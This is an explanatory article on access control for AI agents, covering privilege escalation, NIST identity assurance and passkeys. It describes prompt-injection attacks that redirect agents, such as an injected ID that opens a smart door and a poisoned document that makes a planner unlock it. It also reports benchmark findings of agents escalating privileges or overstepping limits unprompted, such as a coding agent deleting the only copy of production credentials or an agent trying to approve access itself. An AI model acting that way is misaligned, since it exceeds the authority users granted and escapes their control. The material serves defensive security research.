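# Access control for AI agents: verifying identity, enforcing changing permissions and detecting privilege escalation

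## Agents, permissions and what counts as privilege escalation

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read a file, change a record or make a payment, and under which conditions. For most of its history, these programs did a fixed job that a developer had set out in code. An AI agent is a language model that instead pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls over several steps. A tool call is a structured request to software outside the model, with a tool name and arguments. Agents read mail, edit files, buy goods and pass work to other agents, using permissions that people and organisations give them. Controlling their access therefore requires establishing who is asking and which agent is acting, deciding whether to allow each action under rules that may change with the task, and detecting when an agent exceeds its authority.

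### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to find mentions of an event in recent emails and summarize them in a text file. The model searches the mailbox, reads the results, retrieves some messages, reads those, and writes the file.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop formally. An agent receives an observation, which may be the user's query, the result of a tool call or a passage from a database. It combines the observation with its context (what it has already read and done) and returns a reply in ordinary language and a set of new actions. Each action is either a tool call (agent, tool, arguments) or a message to another agent (sender, recipient, message). The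 system adds the reply and actions to the context, carries out the actions and feeds the results back to the agent. The round ends when the agent returns no new actions.

The model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, rather than following a sequence written beforehand. Its context mixes the user's request with tool documentation and text from strangers' documents. Prompt injection exploits this mixing. Instructions in the model's input, often inside a document or tool result, divert it from the user's task. Such instructions can be hard to tell from useful ones. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers keep code, finds that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both. Text on a web page has changed the task, and the user is probably glad of it. The researchers distinguish this from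 an attack by where the text came from and how large a change it caused.

### Permissions, and why they are hard to fix in advance

A principal is a person, agent or service that can hold permissions and answer for actions. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A permission is a rule that lets a principal perform a stated operation on a stated resource, such as reading a file but not writing to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds two terms for agents. A grant is the part of a user's authority that passes to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of one sensitive action or of an enlarged grant. Having a tool on its list does not by itself authorise an agent to use it.

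Least privilege means that a principal holds only the permissions its task needs, which limits the damage from a mistake or a hijacking. This is fairly easy to apply to an ordinary Android app, because the developer picks permissions from a list and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app's function requires them. An agent's task may be defined only by a sentence from the user, such as "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The right policy (the set of rules behind each access decision) would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but not access anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, nobody can write that policy before the user types the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change when the agent's context already holds text from the web.

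Even when a user states a clear goal, the agent chooses how to reach it, and Zhou and Zhang note that it may discover which resource or tool it needs only after seeing an intermediate result. Permissions that cover only the foreseeable steps will block some legitimate work, but extending them to every conceivable step would hardly limit the agent.

Organisations have two established ways of writing such rules. In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) argued that this makes authorisation much simpler to manage. A manager and an analyst can reach different files because of their roles, and nobody has to maintain a separate list of permissions for each of them. Roles work poorly for decisions that depend on several facts at once. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition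 and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) mentions access to medical records that depends on a person's location and recent privacy training. To express this with roles, an administrator has to create many narrow roles with few members, a problem known as "role explosion". Creating a separate role for every task that someone might give an agent would be an extreme case.

Attribute-based access control decides each request when it arrives, by checking attributes of the requester and the resource, and conditions such as the time or the threat level, against a set of rules. For example, a rule might let all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gains access once the hospital records her post, without a change to the rule. Hu and colleagues treat role-based control as the special case in which the role is the attribute.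 They also allow requesters that are not people, such as autonomous services, if they act on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority for the operation. Attributes can describe much of an agent's situation, including the amount of a payment and the agent that requested it. But someone still has to supply the most important attribute, what the user wants done at that moment, which staff directories don't contain.

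### The confused deputy

A program can pass every permission check and still act for the wrong party. It is called a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its permissions for a party that lacks them. The name dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file there, so staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

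None of the obvious repairs worked. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reason to send output there. It could not refuse to write to SYSX, because a user with proper access might want a file there. A list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever someone added one. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for each file. A new system call let it choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's own solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file cannot direct output to it.

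An agent is in much the same position as the compiler, which took a file name from its user, but the agent is more exposed because it reads whole paragraphs from people its user has never met and may act on them.

### Three senses of escalation

In a hypothetical case, Maya is allowed to make payments of up to £10,000 for her employer. She asks an assistant, an AI agent, to pay Arden Supplies £1,840 for invoice 4417. The assistant passes the invoice PDF to a document-reading agent. The PDF contains a new bank account number and a request for an administrator role on the supplier register, where the company keeps its suppliers' details.

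Maya's account does not include the administrator role, so the assistant would exceed the account's permissions if it obtained that role. This would be privilege escalation in the traditional sense. On a multi-user system such as Unix, the term covers a user gaining access to another user's files (horizontal escalation) or full control of the machine (vertical escalation).

A payment of £1,840 to the new account is below Maya's limit, and the payment system would accept the instruction from her. But if the account belongs to a thief, the payment goes beyond what she granted, which was permission to settle one invoice from one supplier.

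Or suppose that Maya lets the assistant look at anything in Arden's folder, and it opens twelve earlier invoices before it pays the current one. Her account and her grant both permit this, but the task does not require it.

| Action by the assistant | Within the account's permissions | Within Maya's grant | Needed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays £1,840 to Arden's real account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
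| Opens twelve earlier Arden invoices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pays £1,840 to a thief's account | Yes | No | No |
| Takes the administrator role | No | No | No |
| Looks up Arden's bank details in the register, which Maya's grant left out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pays a different invoice, for £12,000, because Maya asked | No | No | Yes |

The last two rows matter because a task can need more access than the user granted, or more than the user was entitled to pass on, so need is not always the tightest of the three limits.

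### A formal definition and its difficulties

Ji and colleagues base their definition on need. For a user's query q, they take T_q to be the minimal set of actions required to resolve it. Write Tᵢ for the actions that the agents produce at step i. Privilege escalation occurs if, for some step i, there is an action τ such that

τ ∈ Tᵢ and τ ∉ T_q.

Messages to other agents count as actions, and so do the arguments of each call. For invoice 4417, T_q might contain a message asking the document agent to read the PDF, a lookup of Arden's account details, and one payment of £1,840 to that account.

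The definition works well for the payment to a thief, which falls outside T_q because the arguments are included. The assistant uses the tool that the task calls for, so a control that checked only tool names would miss the problem. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the same gap in CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and a second, quarantined model processes untrusted text. In their demonstration, a homeowner asked a smart-home agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The agent correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. An injected line in the message substituted another ID, so the agent gave the attacker access while following its plan.

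Harmless extra reads are a harder case for the formula. An assistant that opens last month's invoice to double-check Arden's details has gone outside T_q, and the formula puts this in the same category as paying a thief because it contains no measure of harm. The formula also relies on hindsight. An agent that searches two folders for an invoice and finds it in the second did not need the first search, but it could not have known that. Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them. This is a reasonable way to narrow the design of a defence, but the formula does not require an attacker, so it also covers an agent that oversteps unprompted.

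The minimal set may also not be unique. Suppose the assistant can find Arden's account number in either the supplier register or the record of the last payment. There are then two minimal sets, each with a lookup that the other lacks. If T_q is the set with the register lookup, an assistant that uses the payment record instead is wrongly counted as escalating. If T_q is the union of the two sets, an assistant that performs both lookups passes, although it needed only one. If T_q is the intersection, it contains neither lookup, so both plans count as escalation. One possible fix is to judge the run as a whole and check whether all its actions fall within at least one minimal set.

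A plan may need all of its permissions and still disclose more data than another plan that does the same job. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent preparing a report, which can either process approved records locally or retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. They would have the agent first look for an adequate plan that uses only permissions already granted, and propose a change to the grant only if it finds none. They accept that when one plan needs sensitive local files and another needs disclosure to an outside company, neither may be preferable under every policy.

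The formula also misses some actions that ought to count as privilege escalation. T_q is a set, so it does not record how often an action happens. If the payment system times out and the assistant sends the same payment again, the second payment is also in T_q, and Arden may receive £3,680. The formula also has no term for what the user is entitled to request, so it allows the £12,000 payment in the table. Ji and colleagues list queries from malicious users among the routes to escalation, so they evidently mean the user's own limits to count. In practice, need has to be a third limit alongside permissions and grants, because it cannot replace either of them.

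### Why every control is an approximation

Ji and colleagues describe T_q as "oracle-defined" and often unknown in advance. An oracle here is an imaginary observer who knows everything relevant to the task, including facts missing from the request. In Maya's case, the payment to the new account belongs in T_q if Arden really has changed banks, but not if someone has tampered with the invoice. Her request would read the same in both cases, and the PDF could too, so a better language model would not resolve this from the text alone.

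Real controls therefore replace T_q with something a system can check. A role approximates what people in a job usually need. SEAgent, the defence Ji and colleagues propose, looks for risky patterns in how information flows between labelled tools and agents. Progent, another research system, tests tool calls against policy conditions. An approval passes the question to a person, who may not know the answer either. All of these can be too loose or too tight. If the company lets the assistant pay any account up to Maya's limit, a thief can collect the £1,840. If it restricts the assistant to the account in the supplier register, that theft fails, but when Arden does change banks, a genuine invoice will go unpaid until someone updates the register.

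## Listing the ways an agent can exceed its authority

A company that protects Maya's assistant only against tampered invoices may overlook a colleague who types a request into the same chat. Designers therefore need to list the routes to escalation before they choose controls. For each route, the list should record where the instruction or error enters, whose authority the agent then uses, which limit the action crosses (permissions, grant or need) and what trace it leaves.

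One way to draw up the list is to start with the possible attackers. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), lists outsiders who send prompts, people who control content that an agent reads, suppliers of compromised components, insiders, and attackers who have taken over a service that the agent relies on. The next step is to diagram how each attacker could reach something valuable, for example from a web page to a tool command to an altered file. Each arrow is labeled with the technique and the condition it depends on, so the diagram also shows where a control could break the path.

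Ji and colleagues start with the system instead. They take each kind of input and output in their formal model of an agent and ask how an attacker could corrupt it, which gives five routes:

- a malicious user's query;
- a tool result that contains injected instructions;
- a poisoned document store, from which the agent retrieves planted text;
- a message from another agent;
- a tool call by an untrusted third-party agent.

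This method is systematic, but the list can only be as complete as the model. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy, so their list omits malicious tools. It also omits the theft of an access token, a credential that a service checks to determine what the holder may do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists token theft as a threat because a thief can use the token from elsewhere without involving the agent again. A company should add both threats to its list, even though a thief can misuse a token without the agent exceeding its authority.

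### Five routes for an attacker

Ji and colleagues tested single agents in a smart home with an owner and guests. Each agent could read and leave messages, open the front door and grant people access to the door. An attacker with only a guest's rights tried to get the door opened. Each test targeted a system with a published defence.

In the test of a malicious user's query, the researchers put the owner's request to read recent messages and the attacker's command to open the door into one prompt, so the model had to work out whose instructions counted. They report that the attack remained highly feasible against SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, but they give no success rate. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that several people use, describes the same weakness more generally, noting that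 such assistants could follow the person with less authority when two requests conflicted.

The attack on CaMeL described in the previous section tested a tool result. It left the plan intact and changed only an argument, so a log that recorded only tool names would look the same as one for the owner's real request.

The poisoned document store attack targeted IsolateGPT. Its central planner, the hub, assigns each step to an isolated component called a spoke, and the system flags any tool call outside the hub's plan. When the hub read the planted text, it followed the instruction and opened the door. The attack also worked when only a spoke read the text, although isolation should have contained it. The hub passed the intermediate steps of longer plans to an anonymous spoke without detailed permission checks, and that spoke opened the door.

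Larger tests suggest that tool results and document stores need separate entries on the list. Ji and colleagues used InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions, then moved its harmful instructions from tool results into retrieved documents. The attack success rate against an undefended agent rose from 7% to 50% for financial harm and from 22% to 80% for physical harm. IsolateGPT stopped all of these attacks when they came through tool results, but 43% to 55% succeeded when its hub read the poisoned documents, so a defense that works on one route may not work on the other.

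Attack success rates also depend heavily on the test. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports 50 hijacking cases in an environment with 122 real tools. On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that choose each step after seeing the previous result, and 79.05% against agents that plan first.

The smart-lock demonstration covers the two routes that involve other agents. A user installs a third-party web browser application that includes a search agent with hidden instructions to request an unlocked front door before every search. The search agent cannot operate the lock, but the framework, AIOS-AutoGen, broadcasts each message to all agents, and the smart-lock agent unlocks the door when it receives the request. This makes the smart-lock agent a confused deputy. If the search agent had held the unlocking tool, it could have misused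 the tool directly.

Ji and colleagues found that an instruction planted in retrieved content could make even a benign search agent send the same request. They also reproduced the attacks on two other frameworks, including one in which agents message each other directly. They used case studies because they found no large benchmark for this kind of attack, so the results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed.

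*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the problem to developers generally not training models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The message may also leave out the limits of the original task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user allows an agent to summarise invoices, and a message in the inbox requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent that has a valid credential, but does not mention that its own task was read-only. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that the user never authorised a payment.

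### Content can inform an action without authorising it

In most of these demonstrations, an agent treats something it has read as permission to act. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this authority confusion in *AIRGuard*. Under their rule, untrusted content may inform the agent's reasoning, but only the user's task, a protected policy or explicit consent can authorise a side effect. For instance, installation instructions in a software package don't authorise the agent to install something that keeps running afterwards.

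They express the error as a mistaken inference. Let a be a proposed action, H everything the agent has read so far, and g the task and the policy that governs it. Then

Suggested(a | H) does not imply Justified(a | g, H).

H appears on both sides because content can supply facts relevant to the decision, but only g can make those facts a reason to act.

An argument can be accurate and still unauthorized. An email address may be valid and appear in a document even though the person at that address should not receive the file. Plausible wording is also weak evidence of authorization, since an attacker can describe an outside server as an "audit" endpoint. In Maya's case, the new account number may belong to a working bank account and be copied correctly from the PDF. Her request to pay invoice 4417 gives the assistant a reason to read the amount from the invoice, but it does not authorize whoever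 wrote the invoice to decide where her employer's money goes.

Users do delegate some choices to documents. The homeowner in the CaMeL test told the agent to take the daughter's ID from a message, so the message legitimately influenced the argument. Qin and colleagues accept that agents need outside content and do not propose blocking all of it. But someone still has to decide which details a document may determine, and a one-sentence request rarely makes that clear.

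### A shared agent with more access than its users

An honest request can also lead to escalation. Companies often give a shared agent its own service account (an account for software rather than a person), with enough access to serve everyone who might use it. In an article for The Hacker News, the security company Wing Security describes a marketing agent with broad access to customer data. John, a new hire with limited access, asks it to analyse why customers leave. The answer includes sensitive details about particular customers that John could not have opened himself. The logs attribute the access to the agent rather than to John. Wing Security sells monitoring for such agents and does not name the company, so the story illustrates how this kind of escalation can happen but is not evidence of how common it is.

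*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a precise condition for this. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a requester and a resource. The escalation occurs when

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R,

and the agent uses the resource for that user. The paper's example is an employee who asks to see everyone's salary. The employee cannot open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it does administrative work there. This is close to Hardy's compiler, which could write to a directory that its user could not.

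A filter for malicious instructions will find nothing, because there is no injected text. A better model may not help either, unless it has reliable information about what the employee is allowed to see. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes a related weakness in services that hold data for many customer organisations. The model names the customer in the tool call, and the service checks whether the caller may act for that customer. This check can pass even when the model has named the wrong customer. The paper concludes that, because a language model's input does not separate instructions from data, security cannot depend on the model's choice and designers should put the excess authority out of the model's reach.

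### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

An agent with several permitted tools that would do the job may also pick one with far more power than necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens using ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks in eight domains, including databases, healthcare and government. Each task comes with three standard and three higher-privilege tools, and any of the six can complete it alone. Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases.

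In one task, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course, and the agent has five turns to do it. Its standard tools let it submit the enrolment through an adviser, use the registrar's system or update the course list. It also has higher-privilege tools that let it force the entry as an administrator, write directly to the database or edit a file on the server. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", but a second call to the same tool succeeds. The higher-privilege tools always work on the first call.

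The researchers count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a tool t_h while there is another sufficient tool t_ℓ, not yet ruled out, such that

p(t_ℓ) < p(t_h),

where p is the privilege level. In practice, they count a task if the agent turns to a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all three standard ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues later ran the same tasks on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). They also counted higher-privilege calls made after the agent had tried every standard tool once. Those calls were unnecessary too, because a retry would have worked.

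| Model | Before trying all standard tools, Yang and colleagues | Before trying all standard tools, Parkinson and colleagues | At any point, Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4%* | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1%* | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
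| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5%* | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6%* | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 63.4% | 87.7% |

*Weighted average of the published rates for each type of risk.

The last column shows that Kimi K2.5 used a higher-privilege tool at some point in almost nine tasks out of ten, although its rate on the original measure was fairly low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rates, partly because it usually tried each standard tool once and then stopped to report the failure. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks. Neither team tested the newest models. For example, Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to label the tools but did not test it as an agent.

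Temporary errors cause much of the escalation. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. They did not run the tasks without errors, but Parkinson and colleagues tested three smaller models both with and without them. Errors raised the escalation rate from 8.1% to 56.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.1% to 63.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but did not change it for Llama-3.1-8B.

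Most models also used administrator access or bypassed a safety check more often than they chose a tool that affected more people or systems than necessary. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 83.5% for administrator access, 87.1% for bypassing safety checks and 37.4% for tools with an unnecessarily wide scope.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested one such method, AgentAlign, on two models. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score on a separate safety benchmark from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes some sense, since a harmless request like enrolling a student gives the model nothing to refuse.

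They then compared two more direct remedies on small Qwen models. One was an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. The other was further training, first on examples of careful tool use and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with standard tools and penalised early escalation. The instruction helped, but less as errors accumulated. Further training brought Qwen3-8B down from 64.9% to 27.02%, with little change in its scores on general tests.

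The advantage of training may be smaller than this suggests. When Parkinson and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same kind of instruction, its rate fell from 56.6% to 29.8%, though differences in set-up make the two results hard to compare. The share of tasks in which it used a higher-privilege tool at any point barely changed, from 70.4% to 71.7%, so the instruction mostly delayed escalation. Yang and colleagues do not report this share for their trained models, so it is unclear how much of their improvement also came from delaying escalation.

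Parkinson and colleagues also labelled each tool description with the tool's privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. Labels alone mostly changed the order in which models tried the tools. Together with the instruction, they raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without any higher-privilege tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Almost half the tasks were still either unfinished or completed with more privilege than necessary.

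### Escalation without an attacker

These results conflict with Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents escalate only in response to adversarial input. The requests in ToolPrivBench are ordinary, and the errors look like routine maintenance. Forcing an enrolment as an administrator is escalation by Ji and colleagues' definition, because a standard tool would have been enough.

The assumption also affects what SEAgent can catch. Three of its four test rules apply when a sensitive action follows from an unverified source, and the other applies when sensitive personal data would go into an email. If a university has marked all its enrolment tools and agents as trusted, none of these rules will apply, and SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids.

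ToolPrivBench is artificial in one respect, since real systems seldom offer six interchangeable tools. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found unprompted overreach when they gave coding agents 500 harmless tasks and checked for actions outside the user's request. When asked to tidy up a folder, several agents deleted the junk files and also an old-looking file that held the only copy of the company's production credentials.

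The software around the model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tasks when run in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% when run in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The same model had the lowest rate in ToolPrivBench, so a model that is careful about which tools it chooses can still delete files it shouldn't. Some of the recorded violations may be scoring errors. People who reviewed a sample of 50 runs agreed with about three quarters of the violations flagged by the automatic scoring, and all the disagreements concerned one type of task.

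An explicit boundary helps, but agents do not always respect it. When Qu and colleagues removed the statement of what the user had authorised from a smaller set of 76 paired tasks, the rate for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) set 30 security-testing tasks in which an agent could reach the goal only by breaking the stated scope. Claude Opus 4.8 kept to the scope 35.6 percentage points more often than Sonnet 4.6 and also scored higher on capability. A stronger model can therefore keep to its scope more often, but a company cannot assume that the agent will stop whenever the permitted routes fail.

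### The routes in the invoice case

The table applies all seven routes to Maya's company. It assumes the company's systems record document retrievals, messages between agents, and tool calls with their arguments.

| Route | What happens | Sense of escalation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user's query | A colleague with no payment rights uses Maya's open session to request a payment to himself | Beyond the colleague's permissions | A request that Maya does not recognise, followed by a payment from her account |
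| Tool result | The text extracted from the PDF gives a thief's account number, and the assistant pays it | Beyond Maya's grant | A payee account that matches the PDF but differs from the supplier register |
| Poisoned document store | A forged payment guide tells the assistant to send a copy of each invoice to an outside address | Beyond Maya's grant | Retrieval of the guide just before the email, and a record of who uploaded it |
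| Message from another agent | The document-reading agent passes on the PDF's request for an administrator role, and an agent that manages the register assigns it to Maya's account | Beyond Maya's permissions | A role change that traces back to an agent's message, with no request from Maya |
| Untrusted third-party agent | The document-reading agent, installed from outside, uses its own file access to copy other suppliers' invoices | Beyond Maya's grant | File reads by that agent outside Arden's folder |
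| Shared service account | The assistant uses the finance department's account to pay a £12,000 invoice at Maya's request | Beyond Maya's permissions, but within the agent's | A normal-looking payment by the department's account, with Maya's name only in the chat record |
| More powerful tool than necessary | After a temporary error, the assistant pays Arden with a permitted bulk-payment tool that skips the check for duplicates | Beyond the task's need | An error from the ordinary payment tool, then a bulk payment with no retry |

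## Verifying the person who asks and the person who approves

A colleague who uses Maya's open session to request a payment to himself will pass every check on her account, because she signed in that morning. The company needs evidence of who is making the request and, for some actions, separate evidence that someone with the right authority has approved that specific action.

### Proofing, authentication and federation

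Identity proofing happens at enrolment, when the company establishes that an account belongs to a particular real person, for instance by comparing Maya's face with her passport. Authentication happens at each sign-in and shows that whoever is signing in controls the password, key or other credential tied to the account. Federation passes the result of authentication to another system. For example, the company's sign-in service sends the payment service a signed statement, called an assertion, that Maya has authenticated, so she doesn't need a separate password there.

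Any of these can fail while the others work. An impostor hired under a false name can authenticate correctly every day, and a thief can steal the password of an employee whose identity was carefully checked.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) by Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues (2025) define three levels each of identity assurance (IAL), authentication assurance (AAL) and federation assurance (FAL). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the guidelines for US government systems, but other organisations can choose to adopt them.

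| Level | Main requirements | What it resists |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of identity evidence, a check of the main personal details against a credible source, and a check that the applicant owns the evidence | Invented identities and simple impersonation |
| IAL2 | Stronger or additional evidence, usually with an ownership check for every piece | More determined impersonation |
| IAL3 | An on-site session attended by a trained agent, and a biometric sample that the provider keeps | Impersonation at enrolment, and later by someone trying to recover the account |
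| AAL1 | One factor, such as a password | Guessing, through a limit on failed attempts |
| AAL2 | Two different factors, at least one of which resists replay | Theft of a single factor |
| AAL3 | Two factors, including a private key that cannot leave its hardware, and a deliberate action by the user each time | Phishing, copying of the key and use without the owner's knowledge |
| FAL1 | A signed assertion, which may cover several services but which each accepts only once | Forged or reused assertions |
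| FAL2 | An assertion for a single service, which must start the sign-in itself under an existing agreement | An attacker inserting a stolen assertion into another session |
| FAL3 | All of FAL2, plus proof to the service that the user controls an authenticator | A stolen assertion or a compromised sign-in service |

An assurance level doesn't show exactly how an applicant was verified. At IAL2, a provider can check that an applicant owns a document by mailing a code to a validated address. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* accepts this method because it deters large-scale fraud, but warns that relatives and close associates can intercept the letter.

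AAL2 also allows a range of login methods. The authentication volume, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), requires services to offer a phishing-resistant option at this level, but users outside the federal workforce can still choose a password and a one-time code. If the company wants Maya to use a phishing-resistant method, it has to require one.

A strong sign-in can also lose its value in federation if the receiving service ignores its assurance level. The federation volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires the receiving service to set minimum levels for each function and check that every assertion meets them. If an assertion omits a level, the service must treat that level as absent rather than assume level 1.

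### Why a passkey resists phishing

Suppose Maya follows a link to a convincing copy of the payment site and types her password and a six-digit code from her phone. The fake site immediately enters both on the real site, which accepts the code because it is correct, current and unused, and opens a session for the attacker. The code resists replay because it works only once, but the attacker used it first. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* explains that typing a code by hand does not tie it to the session in which the user meant to use it.

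A passkey replaces the code with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays with Maya, on a device or in a service that syncs it between her devices, and the payment site keeps the public key. Signing in works as follows:

1. At registration, Maya's device creates a key pair for the payment site's domain name.
2. At each later sign-in, the site sends a fresh random value, called a challenge.
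3. Her browser identifies the domain it is connected to, and the device looks for a key belonging to that domain.
4. Maya unlocks the key, for example with her fingerprint, and the device signs a response that covers the challenge and the domain.
5. The site verifies the signature with the public key and checks that the challenge and domain are its own.

On the fake site, the third step fails because the device has no key for that domain. The attacker can forward the real site's challenge but cannot get a signature that the real site will accept. This protects Maya even if she never notices that the address is wrong. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires that the protection not rely on the user's vigilance.

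Some smart cards use another method, channel binding, which ties the response to the encrypted connection. NIST considers it more secure because it also stops an impostor who has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real domain. Either method satisfies the phishing-resistance requirement at AAL3. Synced passkeys also resist phishing, but NIST excludes them from AAL3 because syncing requires the private key to leave the device.

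### Getting around a strong sign-in

An attacker can bypass the passkey by stealing a signed-in session. After a sign-in, the site usually gives the browser a cookie containing a secret, which the browser sends with each request. If malware copies the cookie, the attacker can continue Maya's session from another computer without signing in.

Session time limits reduce the damage. Temoshok and colleagues recommend ending AAL2 sessions after at most 24 hours, or after an hour of inactivity. AAL3 sessions must end within 12 hours, and they recommend ending them after 15 minutes of inactivity. Some newer systems also require the browser to prove that it holds a secret key, so a copied cookie is not enough. Neither measure would reliably stop a colleague who sits down at Maya's unlocked laptop five minutes after she leaves.

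An agent's access token is even weaker evidence of Maya's presence, because it may stay valid long after she has closed the application. Temoshok and colleagues forbid services from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is present.

Account recovery gives an attacker another way in. For an AAL2 account, the provider must require one of the following:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods;
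- one recovery code and a remaining authenticator;
- repeated identity proofing, if the provider proofed the account originally.

The same rules apply to an AAL3 account proofed at IAL1 or IAL2. If the provider offers recovery codes through Maya's email and her trusted recovery contact, someone who controls both mailboxes could obtain two codes and replace her hardware key. Recovery requires a comparison with the biometric sample taken at enrolment only if the account was proofed at IAL3. The provider must notify Maya of any recovery, but she may read the message after the attacker has acted.

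A thief may also try to add a new authenticator. Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, argues that the guidelines permit account hijacking because someone can add a stronger authenticator from a weaker session. Let a be the highest AAL currently available on the account and n the highest AAL at which the new authenticator will work. The session must have at least level

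r = min(a, n).

For an account with only a password, a = 1, so adding an AAL2 passkey requires only an AAL1 sign-in, and someone with the stolen password could add their own. But if Maya's account already supports AAL2, adding another AAL2 passkey requires an AAL2 sign-in. Sakimura's objection is strongest for accounts that are moving up a level. The company can avoid the worst case by enrolling Maya's first passkey in person, before it gives her the right to make payments.

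### Why a session is not an approval

Even if Maya's session is genuine and nobody has stolen it, the company knows only that she signed in, not whether she has seen the payment the assistant is about to make.

In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion article in Biometric Update, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes an agent his team was testing, which could file requests for access to dashboards. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried to grant the access itself. The tester's sign-in was valid throughout. Vuppala concludes that a confirmation has no value if the agent can click its own approve button, and that riskier actions should require something the agent cannot produce.

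Step-up authentication is one way to ask a user for more proof of identity. In NIST's example of a dam, an AAL2 sign-in might be enough to view the dam's status, but a stronger AAL3 sign-in would be needed to change the flow of water. RFC 9470, a 2023 extension to the OAuth protocol for access tokens, standardizes how a service requests the stronger sign-in. The service rejects the first request and specifies the authentication level it needs or how recent the sign-in must be. The application then sends the user back to the sign-in service, obtains a token that records the new sign-in, and retries the request.

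Requiring Maya to sign in again would stop the colleague at her laptop if he could not use her passkey. But it would not give the payment service a record of what she had agreed to. If she signs in again to pay Arden, the assistant could use the new token for a different payment unless something else limits the token to the Arden payment.

### Keeping the confirmation out of the agent's reach

Whether an agent can give a confirmation in Maya's place depends on what else it can access. Clicking a button in a browser doesn't prove that she approved if the agent controls the browser. A code sent by email or text message doesn't prove it either if the agent can read her email or the texts that appear on her laptop.

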